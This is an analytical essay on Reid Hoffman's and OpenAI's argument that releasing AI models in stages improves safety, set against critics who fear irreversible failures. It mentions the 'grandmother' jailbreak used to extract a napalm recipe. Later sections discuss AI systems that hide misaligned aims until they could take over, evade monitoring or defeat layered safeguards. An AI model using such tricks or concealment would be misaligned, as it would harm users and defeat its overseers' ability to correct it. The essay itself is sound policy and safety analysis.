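# Reid Hoffman's case for iterative deployment as a path to AI safety

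## How OpenAI came to release its models in steps, 2019 to 2023

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems in steps, watching how people use them, and applying the lessons to the next release. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the term for its own approach and presents it as a safety measure. OpenAI argues that some faults and abuses show up only when the public uses a system, so a developer should find and fix them in weaker systems before building stronger ones. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the professional network LinkedIn and a former OpenAI board member, made much the same argument in interviews in 2023 and then in a book, *Superagency* (2025). Researchers who worry more about catastrophe doubt that the method still works once a single failure can cause irreversible harm.

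Hoffman writes in *The Techo-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to his book, that he was among OpenAI's first donors when it opened as a nonprofit research lab in 2015, led the first investment round in its new for-profit arm in 2019, and sat on its board from 2019 to early 2023. OpenAI (2019) named his charitable foundation among the investors in the for-profit arm and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn, and will leave it in December 2026, as Bishop reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (2026). In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which makes its own chatbot.

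Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying that he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest as he backed more AI companies (Dastin, 2023, *OpenAI's long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board*). But unnamed sources told Semafor that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked him to go (*Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board*, 2023). By June 2026 he was an investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*). So when he argues that careful companies should keep releasing models, he is partly talking about companies he holds a stake in. He raises this objection himself and replies that he invests because he believes in the technology. That may well be true, but he is still an insider on the question of how careful these companies are.

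### The cycle

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives the fullest early description of the method. The developer starts with pre-deployment evaluation, testing the model's abilities and behaviour before release. This includes red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer then opens the model to a small group, often as a private trial, and pilots riskier uses with a handful of customers. While people use the model, the developer reviews what each application is for, limits how much text a customer can generate, and looks for abuse. It corrects problems by retraining the model, adding a filter, rewriting a usage rule or banning a user. It widens access if things go well, and narrows access or withdraws the model if they go badly. It then applies the lessons to the next system and repeats the process.

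The first step can also stop a release. OpenAI (2024) said it would hold back any model that scored above "Medium" on its own risk scale until safeguards brought the score down to "Medium" or lower.

Most of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what users ask of it and cut off their access. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model unseen, and the company cannot withdraw it. OpenAI published the weights at the end of its first experiment in gradual release.

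### GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, which was new. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and release only a small version with 124 million (a figure it first gave as 117 million). It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other groups could rebuild the model.

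OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey by outside scholars. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special, and some saw no reason to withhold it except publicity.

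OpenAI did not set out a plan for the larger versions until May. Under this plan, which it called a staged release, it would make GPT-2 public one size at a time and study the effects after each step. It released the 355-million-parameter version that month and gave the two larger ones to selected partners in AI and security research. The 774-million version followed in August. OpenAI released the full model on November 5 (Synced, 2019).

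The stages did produce evidence. In August OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell University had shown people news articles written with GPT-2. In one group 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. By November the Cornell team had scored the different sizes for credibility on a ten-point scale. The medium model got 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI counted the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. Staged release worked as intended here, since nobody could have weighed the added risk of the largest model without the smaller ones to compare it with.

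Other findings were more worrying. A group that studies extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

OpenAI published anyway, and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not observe what people did with copies on their own machines, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The nine months also do not show that the delay prevented anything. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. GPT-2 may have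 been too unreliable to be worth abusing, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models improved. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI later cited GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", a description that drew objections in 2025.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave MIT Technology Review a more modest defence. He said the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was making one because none existed.

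### GPT-3 behind an interface, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private. On June 11, 2020, it opened a programming interface, or API, through which a customer's software sends text to the model on OpenAI's computers and gets text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, few smaller companies could afford to run so large a model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse, which it could not do after publishing a model outright. The safety reason came third, and only fifteen months earlier OpenAI had said that it was building technology and not commercial products. None of this makes the safety reason false, but from then on the same decisions served both safety and revenue, and an outsider has trouble telling which of the two motivated a given release.

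Access began as a private trial. Before an application could launch, OpenAI reviewed who would use it, how open-ended it was and how its makers planned to deal with abuse. It considered tools that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject especially risky. It promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

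OpenAI also chose which outside researchers got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned that when a developer makes this choice, auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board choose who gets access during a staged release.

In March 2022, after nearly two years, OpenAI described what it had learned. Its main finding was that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. It had built its rules and detection around political disinformation and, for its code-writing model Codex, malicious software. It then stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

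OpenAI had capped the length of its model's output because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, were the greater danger. A laboratory test probably would not have corrected the mistake, because it was about how people would misuse the model.

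OpenAI also learned from people's use of its models that standard academic tests missed many of the risks it was seeing. It built its own classifiers for hate speech, self-harm and similar content, and used them to filter the training data of later models. Customers much preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which had begun as safety research. OpenAI concluded that safety and usefulness often go together, but warned that they would not always do so, because more powerful systems take longer to check and the delay costs money.

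OpenAI also admitted failures. It had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text from the training data less strictly than it might have. It had also been slow to act on misuse where it had no clear policy.

This is the best early evidence for iterative deployment, and all of it comes from OpenAI. The company published no count of incidents by type and was still "exploring" whether to share such statistics, so outsiders could not check how much misuse it had missed.

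### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) called the release the latest step in its iterative deployment and credited lessons from GPT-3 and Codex for some of the safeguards. It pointed in particular to a drop in harmful and untruthful answers achieved with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes obeyed harmful instructions, and it offered prizes for useful reports of problems.

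The launch was less controlled than this account suggests. According to a press report quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice that it had happened. Staff who did know bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days, ten times that guess. OpenAI had decided the size of each step in GPT-3's release, but public demand determined the size of ChatGPT's.

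OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after spending more than six months testing and adjusting the trained model. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to produce factual content. OpenAI said a main source of the factual improvement was ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong, so one release supplied corrections for the next. The 82% figure is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of whatever OpenAI had learned from the public and half a year of internal work, which OpenAI did not separate.

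### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2023

By April 2023, OpenAI had made gradual release its stated policy. It said it could not predict in the laboratory all the ways people would use or abuse its systems, so it released them to a steadily broadening group. It also said that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people contribute more usefully to the discussion once they have tried the tools themselves.

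OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February of that year, looked further ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to release weaker systems first to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations, so that people and governments could make mistakes and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. It said it would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, but it gave no measure for judging when that had happened.

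A developer can learn a good deal from a few weeks of heavy use, but schools, courts and legislatures take longer to adjust. They had less than four months between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Hoffman on releasing and pausing

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed it. Hoffman did not, and he gave his fullest explanation that June to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023). He said a pause would slow down only the people who care about safety.

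He also thought that developers find many faults only by releasing their models. The two men discussed a trick then in circulation, in which ChatGPT refused to give a recipe for napalm until a user asked it to play a grandmother who used to read such recipes at bedtime. "You can't really learn that in advance, not all of them," Hoffman said of such tricks. He added that larger models had so far proved easier to align with human wishes, though he put the evidence somewhere between a hypothesis and a proof.

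Greenberg replied that failures also become more dangerous as models improve. A chatbot might give away a recipe that anyone can find online, but a later system might order the ingredients and hide the purchase. Hoffman called this a great point and said that bad actors were his main worry. He proposed keeping models behind monitored services and not publishing their weights. When Greenberg objected that open models would follow the leading companies' models by a year or so, Hoffman agreed, but hoped that stronger models used by responsible people would defend against weaker ones used by bad actors. This concession is significant because it means monitoring and withdrawal protect the public only from models that careful companies control.

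He was blunter in public that September. At a London festival he called the proposed pause "foolish" and "anti-humanist", and argued that if people had refused to drive until cars had seat belts and crumple zones, they would still be using horses (Prakash, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development*, 2023). Later that year, in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics*, he explained why he had not signed a separate statement either, which described AI as an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He accepted that AI could be such a risk but found the statement naive because it left out how AI might help against pandemics and climate change.

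He wanted much more caution with AI that could radically improve itself, telling Greenberg that developers should go into that very carefully, "if at all, maybe never".

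## Hoffman's argument in Superagency, 2025

Hoffman made his case in *Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future*, published in January 2025 and written with the technology and culture writer Greg Beato. He defines agency as people's ability to make choices and influence their own lives. He uses *superagency* for the result he expects when millions of people gain the same new power at once. In Marketplace's *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he gives the example of the car, which let its owner travel farther and also let doctors make house calls.

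Hoffman sorts opinion about AI into four groups. Doomers fear that it will destroy humanity, gloomers expect job losses and other near-term harm, zoomers want it built as fast as possible, and bloomers want to move quickly but avoid the risks. Hoffman calls himself a bloomer, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as "driving forward while tapping the brakes".

### From prediction to release

Hoffman starts from the claim that people are bad at predicting the effects of new technology. He recalls that in 1961 *Time* magazine reported labour experts' fears that automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", and notes that US unemployment is now lower than it was then. Critics thought the printing press would spread heresy and the car would ruin family life. Optimists were wrong too, and the flying cars of *The Jetsons* never arrived. He concludes that experts and regulators cannot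 design the future in advance, so society has to discover it by trying things.

These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He chose technologies that most people now value, and some of the early fears came true. He told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that nearly a century of religious war followed the printing press (*What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, 2025). If people cannot foresee a technology's harms, they cannot foresee its benefits either. Poor foresight is a reason to keep plans flexible, but not a reason to move fast.

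Hoffman bases his case for speed on competition. He writes that companies and countries compete, that limits become harder to agree on as a technology becomes more powerful, and that coordinating the whole world is "like herding cats—if cats were armed". In a later conversation with Aza Raskin, a critic of the technology industry, in Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*, he called letters demanding a pause "frankly dumb". He repeated his 2023 objection that only careful developers would heed them, and added that the others would then shape the technology.

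Raskin had already argued in that conversation that the race itself is the danger, since it rewards companies for cutting corners on safety. People Matters similarly objects that the failure of past attempts at a pause may show that people collectively did not take the technology seriously, rather than that Hoffman is right. Both objections have merit. Hoffman predicts that coordination will fail, and he could be right even if successful coordination would make everyone safer.

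Hoffman's own account of DeepSeek complicates the forecast. The Chinese company had just released a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, and he took it as proof of how close the competition was. But he told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that as far as he understood, DeepSeek had needed access to ChatGPT to train the model. If followers learn from the leaders' models, a pause by the leaders would slow the followers too, at least for a while. He also said that US controls on chip exports slow Chinese developers without stopping them, and many supporters of a pause want that kind of delay.

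Hoffman thinks that if nobody can predict AI's effects or stop its development, people should get the technology early and find out what it does. The book describes opening AI tools to users with different values and intentions as the "fastest and most effective way" to make them safer (quoted in Arango's review *Superagency*, 2025). These users try a system on tasks its makers never considered, complain when it fails, and can drop it or move to a competitor if it keeps failing. Hoffman trusts this process more than a collective decision, which he told Goldman he had never seen happen. He said that people have a right to build products, that others have a right to adopt them, and that "the market can choose" except with things like cigarettes and opioids.

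Wide use also makes people more comfortable with AI, and Hoffman and Beato count that as a benefit. In a review for the farming news outlet DTN/The Progressive Farmer, which Asia Times republished, Urban Lehner found the idea intriguing because his opinion of AI had improved once he began using it to study Italian. But users' comfort with a tool is poor evidence that it is safe, and people who have come to like it may check its answers less carefully.

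Hoffman, who wants a compass rather than a blueprint, also writes that iterative deployment makes it easier to change "pace, direction, and even strategy" when new evidence calls for it. In principle that includes slowing down. But in his introduction he doesn't name any finding that should make a developer slow down, and doing so would put a company at a serious disadvantage in the race he describes.

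### Why rare failures escape testing

Feedback from real use matters most for rare failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations, and its developer tests it in 1,000 conversations before release. The developer's chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. In a million real conversations, the same failure would happen about 100 times.

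Each of those 100 failures happens to a real user. That may be an acceptable way to find the fault if the bad advice spoils a dinner, but not if it puts people in hospital.

After 50,000 conversations, there is a 99.3% chance that the fault has occurred at least once, and on average it will have occurred five times. A staged release could therefore expose the fault with a twentieth of the harm that a million conversations would cause, if somebody notices it. If users report only one failure in twenty, the developer can expect about five reports from a million conversations, but will probably get none from 50,000.

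More testing would also help, since about 30,000 test conversations would give a 95% chance of catching this fault, and a developer can generate that many with software. Real users add requests that no tester thought of, such as the trick with the grandmother and the napalm recipe. A million ordinary tests may miss a failure that depends on such a request. So the case for learning from release rests more on how inventive and varied the public is than on the number of conversations.

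Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because serious crashes are rare. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) cites a 2016 paper, *Driving to Safety*, which argues that comparing driving records side by side will not be enough and that other measures are needed.

### Innovation as safety

Hoffman and Beato go further in a chapter called "Innovation Is Safety", arguing that continued development produces the features that make a technology safe, as well as exposing its faults. Their example is cars, where better brakes let people drive faster with less danger, and seat belts and airbags protect them in a crash. On this view, engineers learned to build these features because people were already driving.

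Lehner retells one of the book's examples, the electric starter. Early motorists started their engines with a hand crank, which broke many wrists, arms and jaws. Charles Kettering invented an electric starter in 1911, Cadillac offered it the next year, and it eventually became standard equipment. MIT Technology Review's *A Good Start* (2004) confirms that cranks could cause sprains and broken bones, and adds that Cadillac's president knew of the danger because of what had happened to a friend.

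Competition worked well here because the driver who paid for the starter was also the person it protected. Manufacturers have less reason to spend money protecting people who are not their customers, such as pedestrians or those who breathe the exhaust. Similarly, an AI company loses customers if its chatbot keeps giving them wrong answers, but it may not lose any if a customer uses the chatbot to defraud somebody else.

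Seat belts fit the story less well. Some manufacturers offered them in the 1950s, but it took a federal law and the standards that followed to put them in every new American car from 1968. The law passed in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that the industry had pushed back against seat belts and that requiring them was "the right thing", but he argues that the rule came after people had seen what happened on the roads.

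The death rate gives some support to each side. For every 100 million vehicle miles, about 24 people died on US roads in 1921, about 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.3 in 2023. The rate fell by more than three quarters before federal safety standards existed and by about three quarters afterwards. Better roads, traffic laws and medical care helped in both periods, so neither fall measures what manufacturers or federal regulators achieved by themselves. The record shows that a technology can become much safer while people use it, but not that manufacturers would have made cars this safe unprompted.

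Kirkus Reviews criticises the comparisons in *Superagency* as oversimplified. One of its examples is Hoffman and Beato's point that laws against robbery cannot guarantee that nobody will mug you, by which they mean that no regulation can remove all risk. That is true, but few people would repeal those laws because some robberies still happen.

### Precaution and the cost of delay

The book's history of the car is part of an older argument about who should bear the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, a technology stays restricted until its makers show it is safe. Under permissionless innovation, people may launch new products without prior approval, and society deals with harms as they appear. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer argues that a precautionary approach leads to fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth.

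Hoffman adds that precaution can make people less safe. He told Marketplace that someone who demanded proof of zero risk before driving to the supermarket would never get there. He also argued that only AI could detect a severe pandemic and create vaccines fast enough, so restricting AI for fear of killer robots would increase the danger from disease.

Hoffman aims the supermarket example at an extreme version of the principle. Regulators approve medicines with known side effects, and a cautious rule for AI need not demand zero risk either. The pandemic argument is better, because delay does cause harm that cautious people can overlook. But Hoffman weighs one risk against another without estimating the size of either. He would also need to show that vaccine work depends on releasing ever more capable general systems to the public, since a developer could give medical researchers access first.

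In *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (Liedtke, 2025), Hoffman offered a rough test of which risks deserve worry. He does not worry much about a risk similar to that of driving to the airport, but would put more effort into protection if the risk might be existential. At the 2023 death rate, a 20-mile drive carries roughly a one in four million chance of death. Hoffman later told Raskin that he put the chance of the disaster Raskin feared above zero. He gave no figure, though he rejected an estimate of 60% that he attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate. Even one chance in a million would exceed his airport standard, so much depends on the figure he has not given. Lehner wrote that the book also never explains how serious the risk is, and he doubted that innovation alone could contain it.

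### The regulation he accepts

Hoffman supports some regulation of AI. When the Council on Foreign Relations asked what he would do if he were in charge, he began with the gravest dangers, such as terrorists, rogue states, and criminals taking down the power grid. He wants narrow rules against those now. For most other concerns, he wants governments to monitor what happens and talk to the companies, which should be able to explain what they test for and what they have found.

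Hoffman praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which asked developers of the largest models to red-team them and share their safety results. President Trump repealed it on his first day in office, about a week before the book appeared. Hoffman expected most companies to continue the testing anyway. That same month, he told Liedtke that he agreed it was time to ease up on the Biden administration's regulation of technology. The question was about technology in general, so he may have had other rules in mind.

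For harms short of catastrophe, Hoffman wants regulators to define what they want to prevent and how to measure it, then let companies find a solution. His example is video of terrorist acts on social media. He would fine a platform according to how many people saw the video, rather than have a regulator order every platform to delay posts by fifteen minutes. The fine would be small or zero for a single view, larger at 10,000 and larger still at 100,000, and auditors would check the figures. The company would then have a financial reason to look for the best remedy, which might be one no regulator had thought of.

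This could work well for harms that an auditor can count and a company can pay for. It would do much less to prevent a disaster, because a fine cannot exceed what the company owns and comes only after the damage. That may be why Hoffman wants rules set in advance for the worst cases.

Those advance rules are hard to reconcile with his general principle. In Inc.'s *Here’s How LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman Says AI Needs to Be Regulated* (2025), he said that regulation should respond to "what we can actually see" and not to what people imagine. But a rule meant to stop the first AI-assisted attack on a power grid has to address an attack that people have only imagined. So in practice he accepts precaution for some harms. He and his more cautious critics disagree about how many harms call for precaution, and whether a developer can tell beforehand which ones do.

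### Harms that users do not see

Learning from release works only if someone who can act on a harm hears about it. One unhappy user has little influence over a company with hundreds of millions of users. Some harms also go unreported because the people who suffer them don't see them as faults. For example, Raskin, who invented infinite scroll, told Hoffman that social media built to hold people's attention gradually makes them more reactive.

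Hoffman raised a graver example, suicides among people who had confided in chatbots. He said he would not be surprised if chatbots had prevented more suicides than they had caused, and that any technology used by a million people will harm some of them. He compared AI to a vaccine that goes badly for five people in a million and saves 5,000. He had no figures for the suicides. The vaccine is also an odd comparison to use in a case for iterative deployment, since regulators normally require trials before the public receives one. People can accept the five bad outcomes partly because those trials have given them some idea of the benefits and risks.

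Raskin, who had been an expert witness in cases against the chatbot companies OpenAI and Character.AI, answered that only the companies could know how many such deaths their products had prevented or contributed to. He said they had reason not to look, because finding out would create legal liability.

When Raskin called for transparency laws, Hoffman said they "1000% agree". He proposed that the government require companies to answer a fixed set of questions, perhaps in confidence at first. Raskin added that companies should not write the questions themselves and that outside researchers need access to the data. By supporting such a law, Hoffman makes the important concession that complaints and competition will not reveal every serious harm, and that the law must force companies to disclose some of the evidence. Such a law would improve reports like OpenAI's 2022 account of misuse, which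 did not count incidents by type.

### His financial interest

Hoffman answers the charge that his investments colour his views partly by citing his belief in the technology. He adds in the introduction that working closely with AI has let him see its progress first-hand, and that he watches for dangers because he wants it to succeed. All of this can be true, and his investments could still bias his judgement.

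A spokesperson told Goldman that Hoffman invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm through his nonprofit foundation, so any gains will fund his philanthropy. This weakens the objection about his financial interests, but it does not cover his other interests. The week the book came out, he announced Manas AI, a company that uses AI to look for cancer drugs, and cited its work as an example of what AI could do for humanity. People had already told him that he warned of a race with China because he wanted to keep investing quickly. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was thinking of society as well as industry, and that DeepSeek had proved him right about the race. Fortune (2026) still noted his "vested interest" when he compared AI companies the following year.

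Hoffman's stake matters most where readers have to take his word. Anyone can check the arithmetic of rare failures or the history of the seat belt, but his claims about expertise are harder to check. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that people from the industry must help shape regulation because "nobody else actually really understands it", and that academics who are frightened by the scale of these systems do not know how to deal with it. If governments accepted that, they would depend on the companies to judge the companies' own safety. Hoffman's proposed audits would be a partial check, but he described companies being "audited by your own auditors", which leaves open who would choose and pay the auditors.

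## The dispute over gradual progress and irreversible harm, 2025

Hoffman's argument assumes that the faults people find in one AI system help developers make the next one safer. OpenAI spelled out that assumption in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early March 2025. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, called discontinuous progress, developers can only practise for the moment by treating weak systems as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, with the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and releasing systems "aids rather than opposes safety".

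OpenAI qualified this claim, warning that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones and that the risks of some future model might outweigh its benefits. It would probably test such a model in a secure setting. It might then release the model only to trusted users, confine it to a restricted environment, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

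### Whether old safeguards work on new systems

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, provided developers take proper precautions, but objects to relying on it as models become much stronger. He includes GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among plausible examples of sudden change so far, and expects more important ones. New abilities could defeat a developer's safeguards and, at the same time, make the resulting failures more dangerous. He argues that developers who wait for visible harm while AI improves exponentially will respond too late.

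Hoffman's own examples provide the best reply. OpenAI applied lessons from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, and from ChatGPT to GPT-4, so a jump in ability does not make earlier experience useless. But those lessons were mostly about what users asked for and which answers were wrong, so they would help much less with a model that could evade its developer's monitoring.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time (*OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, 2025). He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar. OpenAI can partly control this by releasing more often and in smaller steps.

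OpenAI also relies on layers of protection, including safety training, testing, monitoring and information security, all of which would have to fail before an incident occurred. Mowshowitz replies that a model able to get past one layer could probably get past the others, so when the stakes are high, four such layers may protect about as well as one. In an invented example, four safeguards each miss one dangerous failure in ten. One failure in 10,000 would get past all four if they failed independently, but one in ten would if the same abilities defeated them all.

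### Release and the race

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI also left out the largest effects of releasing ChatGPT. The launch set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Rivals can learn from a released model, and a company that releases every model as soon as it is ready encourages others to do the same. These effects occur whether or not progress is continuous.

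A release can teach developers something useful and still leave them less prepared. If it saves them six months of safety work but attracts investment that brings the next system a year sooner, they lose six months of preparation overall.

Hoffman would answer that rivals will build these systems anyway, so a careful company that holds back only loses influence. This argument is more convincing for a company in the middle of the field than for the leader, whose releases help set everyone else's pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that companies in meatpacking, steamboats and aviation once competed by neglecting safety, and that regulation can end such races by making companies bear the cost of their accidents. But the regulation has to come before an accident nobody can recover from.

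### Brundage on GPT-2

OpenAI said it had held back GPT-2 because it expected discontinuous progress, and used this as its example of the old way of thinking. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in discussions about the release. He replied that it "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment", Nolan reported. Brundage said no part of the gradual release was based on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

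The record from 2019 mostly supports him, since OpenAI's stated fears were about misuse of GPT-2 itself. The best evidence for OpenAI's account is Jack Clark's remark about setting an example for high-stakes research. That sounds like practice for a later danger, but it doesn't show that OpenAI expected the danger to come suddenly.

Brundage was more concerned about what the new account implied for future releases. He thought it treated worries as alarmist and implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI's statement does also say that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But a company that sees every unneeded precaution as a mistake in hindsight will probably take fewer precautions.

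Mowshowitz similarly argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that OpenAI released it gradually to find out whether they were justified. He is wrong to add that OpenAI could still turn the model off, because it had published the weights of each version and could only hold back the next size.

### A failure with no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that learning from weaker systems will not be enough, however small the steps are. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides the development of AI into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, it could succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Developers can safely test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

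*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, compares this to choosing a dictator. You might test your colleague Bob by giving him mock power over a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up if he misbehaved. His good conduct would tell you little about what he would do with an army. Developers could similarly try to trick a weak AI into thinking it had a chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick is different from one that can recognise a real chance. Applying the result to the stronger AI requires a theory of how AI minds change as they improve, and nobody can fully test that theory until a failure would be fatal. Joe Carlsmith calls the same problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

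Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave the strongest reply in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He expects many generations of AI, which will do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's. He thinks the disaster is very unlikely to come without warning, because every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He expects people to see increasingly large failures long before one could kill everyone. He accepts that they might explain these failures away, but wrote that humanity would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

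Barak also expected useful gaps between stages, for instance between an AI as good as a top hacker and one as good as a top hacking team. He cited measurements by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of tasks AI could complete was roughly quadrupling every year. If that growth speeds up, the stages may still come in the order Barak expected, but developers will have less time to learn from each one.

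In the discussion under Barak's post, Yudkowsky answered that continuous progress from one period to the next "does not change the need to generalize across them". He is right, because an AI's abilities can grow smoothly while the result of a failure changes abruptly from a recoverable loss to an irreversible one. But this does not show that lessons from one period will fail to carry over to the next. Another participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Two situations can differ in one important way and still be similar enough for the same methods to work.

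Much depends on whether AIs with bad aims will reveal them while people can still correct them. One participant in the discussion described a hard case in which AIs can reliably hide their aims above some level of ability, X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Developers could then catch and study deceptive AIs only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Barak in effect expects misaligned AIs to keep giving themselves away as they improve, but nobody knows whether they will. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because it cannot settle what will happen before the first superhuman AI. That counts against the authors' confidence, but it doesn't make release safe. Mowshowitz observes that going ahead with a release would be a strange response to great uncertainty about it, especially if nobody could undo it.

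Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers will make good use of the failures they do see. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they describe the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line. When an AI misbehaves, they write, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong inside it.

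### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, reach a much calmer conclusion. They distinguish inventing AI methods from using them, and expect use to spread over decades. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned factories around production lines. Where mistakes have serious consequences, even the technology improves slowly. The program AlphaZero taught itself to play games such as chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely expand driving on real roads any faster.

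On this view, an organisation will not trust an AI with an important decision until the AI has proved reliable in smaller ones, and an AI that takes instructions absurdly literally will fail early. This defence of gradual progress would hold even if AI methods improved very quickly, whereas OpenAI's would not. But an AI that behaved well only while it was weak would pass the smaller tests, just as Bob might. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes both the claim that AI will spread slowly and the claim that people can control advanced AI without aligning it.

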